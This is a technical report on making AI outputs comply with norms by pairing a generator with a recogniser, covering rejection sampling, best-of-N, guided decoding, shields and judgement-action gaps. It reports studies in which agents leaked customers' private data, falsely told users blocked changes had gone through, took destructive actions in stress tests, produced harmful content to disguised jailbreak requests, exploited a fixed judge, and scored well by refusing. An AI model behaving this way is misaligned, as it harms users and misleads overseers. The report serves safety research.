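# Using a model's ability to recognise violations to make its behaviour comply: sampling, critique, guided decoding and shields

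## The generator, the recogniser and how a gap is measured

Several methods for making an AI system keep to a rule split the work between a generator, which produces text or chooses actions, and a recogniser, which judges whether an output or action complies. The split is useful because the ability to recognise violations often differs from the ability to avoid them, even within one model. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that handle text and images, found models that recognised a privacy norm when asked about it but still leaked the private image. A model's *judgement-action gap* is the share of cases in which it does what it has itself judged to be wrong.

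A *norm* here is any rule or standard that an output or action can satisfy or violate, such as a safety policy, a moral rule or a company procedure. The recogniser may be a small classifier, a reward model (a network that scores a reply's quality with a single number), a language model prompted to give a verdict, a program that checks a formal specification, or the generator itself, answering a different question.

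An assistant might handle support messages for a phone company, with access to every customer's record. It may tell customers what the company holds about them, but it must not tell them anything about anyone else. A man writes that his sister's new phone has not arrived and asks where it is being sent. The request sounds reasonable, the assistant can open her record with one lookup, and the obvious helpful reply contains her address.

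Real agents fail at this kind of task. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) asked agents in a simulated Salesforce system for other customers' contact details and orders, and for internal company information, and found that the agents showed almost no awareness that any of it was confidential. The problem persists in newer models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 current models three times on each of 41 business tasks. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, the model tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience.

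### What a language model samples from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(z_{v'})}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a message $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in view of everything before it:

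$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_k \pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

So the assistant has a distribution over replies to the brother's message. If it answers the message 100 times, perhaps 20 of the answers give the address away, which is a *violation rate* of 20%. The other 80 comply, so the generator can produce a good reply, and the remaining task is to find one.

*Coverage* is the probability that the generator produces a compliant output or, with several draws, that at least one complies. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity for correct answers Pass@K. They point out that it limits how well any selection rule can do, because a recogniser can only choose from the answers that were generated.

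### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A recogniser usually returns a score. This section assumes that scores run from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the reply is more likely to comply. One can get such a score from a language model by asking it whether the reply follows the rule and taking the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. For example, a reply might be accepted if it scores 0.5 or higher.

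A recogniser makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a violation and a *false rejection* when it refuses a compliant output. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies reveal someone else's data. At a threshold of 0.5, the recogniser might stop 180 of them but also refuse 40 of the 800 harmless replies. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might stop 196 but also refuse 160 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Only a better ordering of the scores reduces both. A common measure of that ordering is how often the good case scores higher, across all pairs of one good and one bad case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to agents' confidence in their own work, so that users can set acceptance thresholds.

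Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a recogniser when violations are rare. If 2% of replies violate the norm, a recogniser that passes every reply is right 98% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict.

An *oracle recogniser* makes neither error because the experimenter has given it the true labels. Nobody can deploy one, but it shows the best result a method could reach with a given generator.

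### Four places to intervene

The simplest way to use the recogniser is to score complete replies. For example, the assistant writes five replies to the brother and the recogniser scores each one. *Best-of-N* draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. *Rejection sampling* draws outputs until one passes the threshold, and abstains if it reaches a limit first. Both methods leave the generator unchanged and use computation on replies that no customer reads.

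The generator can also repair a single draft. The recogniser criticises the draft, for example by pointing out that the second sentence gives the sister's street, and the generator writes a new version in response. This may take fewer drafts, but it requires more of both components, because the criticism has to locate the fault and the revision has to remove it without adding another.

The recogniser can also act while the reply is half-written. Suppose the text so far is "Your sister's phone is on its way to". It contains no address yet, so a classifier trained on finished replies may well pass it. A *value function* instead estimates the expected final score from the text so far, which here is the probability that the finished reply will be compliant. The software can then make tokens that lead towards the address less likely and tokens that lead away from it more likely.

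An assistant with tools can open records, change delivery addresses and send messages, and some of these actions are irreversible. A *shield* sits between an agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification. Sadon and colleagues put a gateway, which is similar to a shield but far less selective, between their agents and the simulated business systems. It checked every call, let reads through and stopped anything that might change data, whether or not the change broke a norm. No customer records were damaged, but blocking an action does not stop the agent from making false claims about it. The most common violation, in 290 runs, was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the agent told a customer or colleague that a change had gone through when the gateway had just refused it.

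### Policies, rewards and Q-values

Shields come from reinforcement learning, which has its own vocabulary for generators. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, after which the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

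The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In the notation of the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the same expectation with the first action chosen by the policy. In text generation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a compliant reply and 0 for any other, and $\gamma$ is 1, the value of a half-written reply is the probability that the finished reply will comply, as above.

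Suppose the phone company rewards its assistant for closing tickets. Sending the address closes the ticket almost every time and has a Q-value of 0.9, while asking the sister to get in touch herself has a Q-value of 0.6. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value sends the address, because its reward doesn't penalise breaking the norm. A shield removes that action from the agent's options. *Policy shaping* leaves the reward unchanged and uses a second signal to change the agent's action preferences directly, for example by lowering the preference for any action that a recogniser classifies as a breach.

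### The share of the gap closed

Methods this different need a common yardstick. Write $v_0$ for the violation rate of the generator alone, $v_m$ for the rate with the method in place and $v_*$ for the rate when an oracle recogniser replaces the real one. Then

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{v_0-v_m}{v_0-v_*}$$

In an invented example, the assistant alone reveals data in 20% of cases, the method reduces this to 8%, and an oracle choosing among the same drafts would reduce it to 2%. The oracle's remaining 2% is due to coverage, because every draft for those messages reveals data. The method removed 12 of the 18 percentage points it could have removed, so it closed two thirds of the gap. A fraction of 1 means the real recogniser did as well as a perfect one, and a negative fraction means the method increased the violation rate.

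The formula above has the same form as an earlier measure, the "performance gap recovered". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported it for strong models trained on labels produced by weaker ones. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with true labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the measure in terms of errors, which gives it exactly the form used here.

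*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses *generation-verification gap* to mean the improvement a model gets by selecting among its own outputs with its own judgement, compared with a single draw. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same phrase for how far the real verifier still falls short of the oracle. If the assistant in the example is its own recogniser, the first quantity is 12 points and the second is 6, and the share of the gap closed is the first divided by their sum. A larger gap is better in the first sense but worse in the second. This report uses the first sense from here on.

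The share of the gap closed describes the recogniser but gives little information about the danger that remains. A method that cuts violations from 20% to 19%, where an oracle would reach 18.5%, closes two thirds of the gap, though most of the violations remain. Reports should therefore give the raw violation rates alongside the share.

Many studies never run an oracle. The fallback is the relative reduction, $(v_0-v_m)/v_0$, which assumes that a perfect recogniser would have brought violations to zero. For any method that helps, this is the lowest value the share can take (60% in the invented example, against the true 67%). *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case close to the phone company's. Its checker makes a model list each flow of personal information and judge it before acting. This cut GPT-4o's leaks from 33.06% to 8.32% of cases, a relative reduction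 of 75%. The paper also tests a partial oracle, in which the model is given the true list of flows but still has to judge them itself, and leaks fell to 4.26%. Measured against that figure, the checker closed 86% of the gap. A full oracle would presumably do at least as well as the partial one, which would put the true share between 75% and 86%.

### Why compliance needs a second number

Rabanser and colleagues define compliance as the share of tasks without a violation. By this measure alone, an assistant that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would score perfectly on a rule against revealing people's addresses, even though it is useless.

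One remedy is to count only the cases where the system attempted the task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested agents that work across a user's email, calendar and similar applications, and divided the leakage rate $L$ by the share of cases the agent did not refuse, giving $L/(1-R)$. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and refused 1.7%, so its corrected rate is 14.0%. Another proprietary model looked nearly as careful, leaking in 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% and leaked in 32.4% of the rest. Wang and colleagues similarly recompute the leak rate over helpful answers only. By this measure, GPT-4o with the checker leaks in 9.22% of cases instead of 8.32%, so evasion explains little of its improvement. However, its average helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

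Sadon and colleagues built a check for unwarranted refusals into their tasks. Several tasks have a "safe twin", which looks the same except that the request is legitimate, and refusing it counts as a violation. In one pair, a customer's comment claims that the company approved a 20% credit. Staff had rejected the credit in the original task but approved it in the twin. Even with this check, the violation rate doesn't show how often a model does the task correctly. The four models with the lowest violation rates broke the rules in 22 to 24% of answered runs. One of them, Nova Pro, did the task correctly in 30 of 123 runs, while another, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 88.

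### Why recognising can be easier than producing

The gap arises partly because a model writing an answer makes a long series of choices, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result, while a model judging an answer makes only one choice, yes or no. Motwani and colleagues write that, for fiction, generation involves a search over a vast space of possible answers and evaluation does not.

Training seems to follow the same order. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it, and later training on unrelated material damaged their ability to supply it far more than their ability to confirm it. When the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. The experiment did not test norms, but if they behave like facts,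 a model retrained on a revised company policy might keep approving replies that follow the old one.

In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the steps of their own solutions, and each graded steps correctly more often than it had produced correct ones. A grader that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so a higher score reflects some ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

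One might still suspect that a model must be able to produce good answers before it can learn to judge them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved otherwise. They considered a language model $\pi$ that serves as its own recogniser, scoring an answer by how much likelier training has made it than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

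$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive constant. Call the model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. The theorem states that a model can be such a verifier even though its total probability of giving a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

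The score depends on a ratio of probabilities, while generation depends on the probability itself, so a model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one. If we multiply the probability of every correct answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one. With $\delta/\beta=2$ the factor is about 7.4, so a model that began with a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly ends with a chance below eight in a million.

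The theorem shows only that such models exist. To see whether ordinary training produces them, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new networks, the trained model distinguished real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy, but it generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

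Even a flawless recogniser doesn't help methods that select among finished outputs when coverage is close to zero. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) describes a class of problems where a learner can work out the rule for valid strings from examples, but cannot then generate by rejection sampling because valid strings can be exponentially rare. For another class, it proves, on a cryptographic assumption, that an algorithm can efficiently find a rule to fit any set of labelled examples, but no efficient algorithm learns to sample. The paper's standard for sampling is more demanding than a support assistant's task, because the generator must learn from valid examples alone and cover the valid strings almost evenly, while the assistant needs only one acceptable reply.

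Checking can also lose its advantage over generating. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a verifier that inspects a solution step by step and accepts only one correct sequence. If each step has few possible values, one can generate the solution by trying every value at each step and keeping the one the verifier accepts. Steering text token by token uses the same approach with a much less reliable judge.

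This kind of hardness does not explain the phone company's problem, though. Withholding the sister's address is no harder than revealing it, and the assistant in the example already withholds it four times out of five. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4o produced before it leaked private details, and found that it dealt with finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy, even when the prompt asked for discretion. In such cases the recogniser may do better simply because it is prompted to check for a violation.

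## Evidence that models judge norms better than they follow them

Every method that steers a generator with a recogniser depends on the recogniser detecting violations that the generator would otherwise commit. When the same model does both, a simple test is to describe a situation and ask the model which action is right, then put it in that situation in a separate conversation and see what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies this test to small open models, using 248 scenarios.

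Claude and GPT each wrote half of the scenarios. Each scenario sets a norm against one of five pressures: a target that is easier to reach by lying, a user who keeps disagreeing without new evidence, a forbidden shortcut, loyalty to one's own group, or a gain that leaves someone absent worse off. Reblitz-Richardson fixed the scoring rules before any scenario existed and logged every later change.

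### One situation, asked two ways

In one scenario, Dana works in the administration office at Bellview Hospital, where the average emergency-room wait this quarter is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the director has said the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes with a note about the hours staff filled in by hand, adjust those hours and enter 29, or ask for an extension.

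The judging version tells this story in the third person and asks which option Dana should choose, and why. The acting version begins "You are Dana" and asks only for the letter of an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged the honest entry right, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Changing "Dana" to "you" might alter the answer by itself, so every scenario has a second version without the incentive. In the hospital scenario, this version replaces the bonus and the threatened jobs with mundane details, and in most attempts the model no longer enters 29. In a positive control, the operator instructs the model to take the violating action, which shows how large a gap the test measures when there certainly is one.

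Reblitz-Richardson's main result covers only scenarios where OLMo-3's judgement was stable and its actions broke the norm in at least 15% of attempts. In 19% of these scenarios, the model took an action it had judged wrong on most attempts. The figure was 10% with the incentive removed and 58% under the positive control. Because the scenarios were selected partly on the model's own actions, the 19% does not estimate how often it contradicts itself in general. When each scenario is compared with its matched version without the incentive, the incentive adds 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 19.

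A more sensitive measure replaces the majority vote with the probability that the model gives to the violating option. This averaged 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging, against 0.28 and 0.16 on the twins. The part of the gap due to pressure is

$$E=(p_{\text{act}}-p_{\text{judge}})-(p^{\text{twin}}_{\text{act}}-p^{\text{twin}}_{\text{judge}})$$

which comes to 0.054 before rounding, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.086. So the incentive has a real effect, but most of the difference between acting and judging is there without it.

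The scenarios that failed the selection also show this model's limits as a recogniser. Of the 208 scenarios in the four main families, 74 passed. In another 74, the model's judgement was unstable. In 38, it rarely or never broke the norm, so a recogniser had nothing to fix. In the remaining 22, it broke the norm and judged the violation to be right, so its own verdict would not have helped.

The gap doesn't seem to come from unstable judgements. A model that judges at random will sometimes contradict its own actions, which could look like a gap, but $E$ rose to 0.079 in the 67 scenarios where all four wordings of the judging question got the same answer.

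### How much of the gap is thinking time

The comparison favours the judge because OLMo-3 reasoned in writing before it gave a judgement, but had to act with a single letter. The twins have the same imbalance, so $E$ corrects for some of it, but the one-in-five figure does not.

Reblitz-Richardson also collected judgements as single letters, which allows a rough estimate of how much thinking time contributes to the gap between acting and judging. On the same selected scenarios, the gap was 0.18 when the model reasoned before judging and 0.084 when it judged immediately, and $E$ fell from 0.054 to 0.030. Thinking time therefore seems to account for about half of the gap. The rest remains when the two questions differ only in whether the text addresses the model as Dana or tells it about her.

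A recogniser can reason before it gives a verdict, so anyone building one can still make use of the half of the gap that comes from thinking time. But a simpler fix may be to let the generator reason before it acts. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on OLMo-3 and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shows the same kind of gap. The acting model got 512 tokens to think about what was at stake. In a control condition, it used the same number of tokens to restate the situation without evaluating it, so that any difference would come from the content of the reasoning, not its length.

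Reasoning cut the probability of the violating option by 28% on OLMo-3 and by 70% on Llama-3.1, relative to the control. These figures are not comparable, because Llama-3.1 finished reasoning within the budget in 90% of attempts and OLMo-3 in 8%. The proportional reductions were about as large on the twins, so reasoning made violations less likely in general. The experiment was too small to show whether it also counteracts the incentive specifically. On OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the norm to the neutral restatement produced about a third (interval 18% to 64%) of the reduction that reasoning did.

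In nearly all of these scenarios the permitted option is also the less harmful one. To separate following rules from reducing harm, Reblitz-Richardson built 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule lets an absent person suffer a loss. The agent can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to prevent the loss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the third party in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it. It switched directly between obeying and breaking the rule in 44 cases, and in 42 of them it switched to obeying. OLMo-3 also moved towards obeying the rule. Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the approver, but reasoning changed its behaviour much less than in the earlier scenarios.

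Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of these scenarios by hand and chose to break the rule in nine. If the violation rate counted departures from the written rule, the models' change would count as an improvement.

### The same weights, two training recipes

Not all language models show this gap. Reblitz-Richardson measured $E$ on five models, using a larger set of 586 scenarios that were not filtered by any model's behaviour. The models answered with single letters both when judging and when acting. The table gives the results in percentage points. The control column shows how much each model's actions changed when it was ordered to violate the norm.

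| Model | Trained as an assistant by | Control | $E$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 49.7 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 61.5 | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) |
| Tulu 3 | Ai2 | 60.2 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | 51.9 | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | 50.1 | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) |

The test can clearly detect a large gap on every model, so the three results near zero mean that any gap there is smaller than about one or two points. The averages are low partly because many scenarios don't tempt a given model. On the scenarios that did tempt each model, after correcting for selection, $E$ was 7.3 points for OLMo-3 and 14.3 for Llama-3.1. It was still about zero for Tulu 3 and GPT-OSS-20B, and Qwen2.5 had too few such scenarios to tell.

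Meta and Ai2 built Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 from the same Meta base model, each using their own data and methods. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the gap, and the difference between the two models is 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.7. The gap is already absent from Tulu 3 after the first stage of Ai2's training, so the cause probably lies early in post-training, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to identify it. Ai2 also trained OLMo-3, which does have a gap, so the developer alone doesn't predict whether a model has one.

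All five models are small by current standards, and the evidence on larger ones is less controlled. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. It cites stress tests in fictional companies, where models that did well on tests of moral judgement took destructive actions when goals conflicted. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten frontier models reported in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 advice scenarios. The correlation was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for human participants. A weak correlation of this kind does not show that any of the advice was wrong.

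Some mismatches are not violations. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged one patient responsible for a situation but refused to give that patient lower priority for treatment, saying this would be unfair. More reasoning widened this gap. The models seem to hold that blame shouldn't decide who gets care, which is a consistent position, so a recogniser that forced the two answers to agree would be correcting something that isn't a mistake.

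### Safety tests that point both ways

Tests of harmful requests produce much larger gaps. An early study, *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (2023), used 500 requests designed to draw out unsafe replies. Every model tested scored higher at analysing the faults in its replies than at writing harmless ones. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified all of them as harmful when asked, but replied safely to only 21%. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) reports a similar result with another disguise: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised every request as harmful but resisted 34%.

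Every request in these sets was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also score 100%. Ding and colleagues counted mismatches in both directions across four kinds of disguised request. Qwen2.5-7B recognised the harm but produced it anyway in 62% of cases, and missed the harm but replied safely in 6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 21% and 15%.

Training can also remove this gap. Ding and colleagues rewarded each model for replies that the model itself judged safe. On the kinds of disguise used in training, the total rate of mismatches fell from 68% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

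With undisguised requests the gap reverses, and models follow norms better than they judge them. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests in several forms. In one, the model answered the request; in another, it chose the better of a harmful answer and a refusal; in a third, it judged whether a single given answer was safe. All 13 models failed more often at choosing and judging than at answering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests but failed 66% of the choices, where random guessing would fail 50%, and 43% of the safety judgements. Claude 3 Haiku, the best of the group, failed 0% at answering, 4% at choosing and 8% at judging.

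The three rates don't measure quite the same thing. A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing, which needs little discernment, while the judging test contains as many harmless answers as harmful ones and also penalises false rejections. Some models also refused to choose when tested. These refusals made up 14 points of Llama-2-13B's 32% failure rate on the choices, but under 4 points of Llama-2-7B's 56%.

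Disguising the requests brings part of the gap back. Mistral-7B's failure rate in answering, for example, rose to 47%, above its 40% in judging, and six of the 13 models became worse at answering than at judging. So the same model can appear better at judging or better at answering, depending on how hard each test is.

The prompt also affects how well models judge. Three worked examples cut Llama-3-8B's failure rate in judging from 43% to 16%. Asking for reasoning first made safety judgements worse in 12 of the 13 models, and raised InternLM2-7B's failure rate from 15% to 33%. Mou and colleagues suspect that their models wrote harmful material while reasoning and that this biased the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson found instead that reasoning helped, but the models in that study were newer and reasoned before acting.

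### Selecting among a model's own answers

A recogniser can be less accurate than the generator and still improve its output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this measurable with a formula that covers any pair of generator and recogniser. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of the outputs of a generator $f$. A recogniser $g$ gives each output a score $\hat u_g$, and a weighting function $w$ makes outputs with good scores more likely:

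$$f_g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)),\qquad \text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

If $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, this is rejection sampling. If $f$ and $g$ are the same model, it is the generation-verification gap.

Take a single message to which a share $a$ of the generator's replies comply. Suppose that the recogniser accepts a share $T$ of the compliant replies and a share $F$ of the violations. Among accepted replies, the compliant share is $aT/(aT+(1-a)F)$, and subtracting $a$ gives

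$$\text{gap}=\frac{a(1-a)(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

The gap is positive whenever $T$ exceeds $F$. Suppose the phone company's assistant complies 80% of the time, and its recogniser accepts 70% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. The recogniser is right only 68% of the time, but 87.5% of the replies it accepts comply. Llama-3-8B's 43% failure rate on an evenly split set implies a $T$ about 0.14 above $F$, which would still be of some use if the model's own replies were as easy to judge as the test answers.

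Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each prompt's improvement by the largest improvement possible. When compliance scores 1 and a violation scores 0, the relative gap is the relative reduction in violations on each prompt, averaged over prompts.

In one study, researchers drew 128 answers per question from models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and had each model check every answer once. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from their own verdicts, even though some of their answers were right. Among larger models, the relative gap between checking and generating grew with training compute, at least when the model wrote out its reasons before giving a score. When a different model did the checking, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder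 to spot. A small checker may therefore become less useful as its generator improves.

A model may struggle to check answers that are easy to check in theory. Filling in a sudoku grid is much harder than checking one, but on four-by-four puzzles most models could not improve by checking their own grids. Qwen-2-72B was an exception. It solved 9% of the puzzles in a single draw, and using its own checks to select among several draws added 17 percentage points. On trivia questions, the gain from self-checking was close to zero for every model. Qwen-2-72B answered 41% correctly and gained less than half a point. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, also found that several open and commercial models were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at producing an answer.

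Creative writing has no answer key, so testing a model's judgement of it requires another judge. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write $N$ stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the selected stories better than single draws from $N=2$ onwards. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the 8B model at every $N$. Because this gap between judging and writing is measured by GPT-5.2's judgements, part of it could reflect a taste that GPT-5.2 and the Qwen models share. Human judgements give some reassurance. Motwani and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own pairwise preferences, adding new criteria during training, and three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

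The criteria had to keep changing because a fixed recogniser is easy to exploit. When Motwani and colleagues trained against a fixed list, the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps, but the judge's scores kept rising.

Models can sometimes confirm facts they cannot recall, which seems at first to contradict the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues, who used invented facts to show that models learn to confirm a fact before they can supply it, also tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a score to check, it confirmed 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. The advantage also depends on how well the training data cover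 a fact. With little coverage, the models could do neither task. With more, they could confirm facts but not recall them, and with enough, they could do both. More coverage closed the gap, but longer reasoning did not.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, while Song and colleagues had each model check mistakes that it had just made. A model that has learned the wrong score will give it when asked and confirm it when shown. The phone company could be misled in the same way if it tests its recogniser on leaks that its staff wrote. The recogniser may catch all of them but then pass a draft in which the assistant has confused the sister's record with the brother's, because the same model makes the same mistake when it checks.

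## Sampling several outputs and letting a judge choose

A recogniser that misses some leaks can still help to choose among drafts. The phone company's assistant gives away the sister's address in about one reply in five, so several attempts will usually include an acceptable reply. Software can use the recogniser in two ways to pick a reply.

*Rejection sampling* uses the recogniser's verdict:

1. Draw one reply from the generator.
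2. Score it with the recogniser, and return it if the score reaches the threshold.
3. Otherwise discard it and draw another.
4. After N refused drafts, abstain, for example by passing the message to a member of staff.

*Best-of-N* uses the recogniser's ranking:

1. Draw N replies independently.
2. Score all of them.
3. Return the one with the highest score, whatever that score is.

Best-of-N needs no threshold, which suits reward models. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train a reward model $r$ on pairs of replies, using people's choices between the two. The model predicts each choice from the difference between two scores:

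$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Adding the same number to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score has no natural zero. The highest-scoring of five drafts may therefore be a good reply, or only the least bad one if all five are leaks.

### What rejection sampling leaves behind

Let $p$ be the probability that a draft complies, $a$ the recogniser's false acceptance rate and $b$ its false rejection rate. A draft can pass because it complies and the recogniser accepts it, which has probability $p(1-b)$, or because it breaks the norm and the recogniser misses this, which has probability $(1-p)a$. The probability that a draft passes is therefore

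$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a$$

and the share of violations among accepted replies is

$$v=\frac{(1-p)\,a}{q}$$

If the drafts and verdicts are independent, the software needs $1/q$ draws on average to find a reply that passes. With a limit of N draws, it abstains with probability $(1-q)^N$. The table gives the results for a recogniser with $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$.

| Compliance rate $p$ | Violations, single draft | Violations, accepted replies | Average draws, no limit | Abstentions, limit of 5 |
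|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 49% | 5.4 | 36% |

The same recogniser makes a good generator very safe but leaves a bad one violating the norm in about half of its accepted replies. For both generators, the check multiplies the odds of a violation by $a/(1-b)$, here about 0.105. This reduces odds of 1 to 9 to roughly 1 to 86, but odds of 9 to 1 only to about even.

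The formula for $v$ does not depend on the limit $N$, so for a single message, a higher limit reduces abstentions without changing the violation rate among accepted replies. Across many messages, a higher limit can increase violations because $p$ varies. Suppose the assistant's 20% violation rate arises because every draft leaks for one message in five and no draft leaks for the rest. For those messages that always leak, $p$ is zero, so each new draft is another chance for a leak to get past the recogniser. The probability that one does is $1-(1-a)^N$, which is 10% with one draft, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Raising the limit from one draft to ten would increase leaks from 2% of all messages to 13%.

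### When the recogniser makes the generator's mistakes

In these formulas, $a$ is the false acceptance rate on the violations that this generator produces. A test on leaks written by staff can understate it, especially when the generator and the recogniser are the same model or closely related.

Suppose 30% of the assistant's leaks happen because it misreads whose record is open, and the recogniser accepts all of these because it makes the same mistake. The recogniser still misses one in ten of the other leaks, as in the staff's test. The true false acceptance rate is then $0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.37$. With a generator that complies 90% of the time, 4.1% of accepted replies leak data, instead of the 1.2% expected from the test.

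Training a model on its own safety verdicts, as Ding and colleagues did, can widen this difference. The training removes violations the model can recognise, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it can't. Using the same model as a filter afterwards may therefore achieve little.

Sampling more drafts also helps less than the formula suggests, because the same misreading tends to recur across drafts. Having people label a sample of the generator's own drafts gives a more reliable estimate of $a$. Giving the recogniser information that the generator overlooked, such as the message sender's account number, may also help.

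### How far best-of-N can move a generator

Best-of-N changes the distribution of replies, and the usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of how much likelier each returned reply has become:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_N}\left[\log\frac{\pi_N(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_N$ is the distribution after selection, and logarithms are natural. To calculate the divergence, describe each reply by $u$, the share of the generator's replies that score below it. If no two replies tie, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 for a single draft. The highest of N such values has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which gives

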